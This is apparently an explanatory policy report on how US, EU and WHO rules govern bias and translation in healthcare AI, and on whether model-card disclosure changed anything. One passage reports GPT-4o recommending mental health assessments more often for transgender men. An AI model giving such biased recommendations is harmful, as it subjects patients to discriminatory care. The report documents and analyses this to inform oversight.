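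When the government issued the rule, it said that in judging whether a hospital's efforts were "reasonable," it would consider the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as intended, whether it had a process for evaluating tools, and what the developer had told it about possible discrimination. Bonta argues that dropping the model card will make compliance harder. That is surely true for a conscientious hospital, but it could make compliance easier for a less conscientious one, because a hospital that received no warning from its vendor can more plausibly say that its efforts were reasonable.

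### Human review of machine translation

The 2024 rule is much more specific about translation. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex or technical language. Discharge instructions with drug doses would meet at least one of these conditions. This requirement fits the evidence better than the other legal requirements discussed here, given how often machine translations into Somali and Chinese contained serious errors.

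The rule could lead a hospital to send patients home with English instructions instead of translated ones. That would be unlawful, since the rule also requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to give these patients meaningful access. But the New England hospital described earlier seldom gave patients translated instructions, even though federal language access rules already existed. Missing translations are easier to overlook than wrong ones, which leave written evidence of a violation.

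### What remains in force, and who enforces it

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule. According to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register, the court voided them only to the extent that they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, and the rest of the rule remains in force. The list of voided provisions does not include the sections on decision tools and machine translation.

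The decision still matters for language models. In Omar's tests, GPT-4o recommended mental health assessments more often for transgender men. The Office for Civil Rights, which enforces Section 1557, says it can't and won't enforce the voided provisions, so a transgender patient who received such a recommendation would have a much weaker federal complaint. State law may still help, since Bonta's letter lists gender identity among the traits for which algorithmic discrimination can be unlawful.

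There appears to be no public case of the Office for Civil Rights penalizing a hospital over a language model. The closest example of enforcement is the Texas attorney general's settlement with a healthcare AI developer in September 2024. According to the California letter, the company had made false claims to providers about its products. The case concerned the company's honesty toward hospitals rather than discrimination against patients, but it shows a weakness of any disclosure rule. A model card is only as reliable as the vendor's account of its own product, and a hospital that can't run its own tests can't check that account.

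### Europe and the World Health Organization

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This duty has applied since August 2026. It covers a chatbot that answers patients, but probably not a draft that a nurse edits and sends in her own name, so its effect is similar to that of California's law.

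The Act has much stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software for triaging emergency patients and AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. A tool that only drafts messages would usually not count as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias and, where appropriate, report how well the system performs for particular groups. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage, and August 2028 for AI in medical devices.

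The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models isn't binding, but it goes further than either. It recommends that governments require independent audits once a model is in wide use, with published results broken down by traits such as age, race and disability. The results would give hospitals much of the information that vendors could leave off a US model card.

### Have these laws changed anything?

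No study appears to show that model cards, patient notices or the threat of liability changed which tools hospitals buy, how developers design them or how patients fare. ONC cited this lack of evidence as a reason to drop the cards, though it had given them little time to work. Vendors had to comply from January 2025, and ONC proposed ending the requirement that December. A hospital with a multi-year software contract may not have made a purchase in that time.

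The rise in hospitals' bias testing between 2023 and 2024 is not good evidence for the cards either, because the cards were not yet compulsory. Vendors may already have been preparing for the rule, which ONC published in January 2024, but the surveys can't show that this caused the rise. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an online guide, says the rule led several academic medical centers to adopt the card as a standard format. If so, those centers may keep asking for it, but they are also the hospitals most likely to have examined their tools anyway.

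Obermeyer's team needed a health system's data, but not a disclosure law, to correct the software that used spending to measure medical need.

Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorization (an insurer's advance decision on whether to pay for a treatment) also suggests that records of what a tool did are more useful than a description of the tool. Nonalgorithmic reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue to get the trial's records. The records showed that the government had sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and approvals rose to 84 percent after human clinicians reviewed the cases, so the reviewers overturned more than half of the AI's refusals (22 of every 38). A model card would not have included that figure, because it came from checking the tool's decisions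 after launch.
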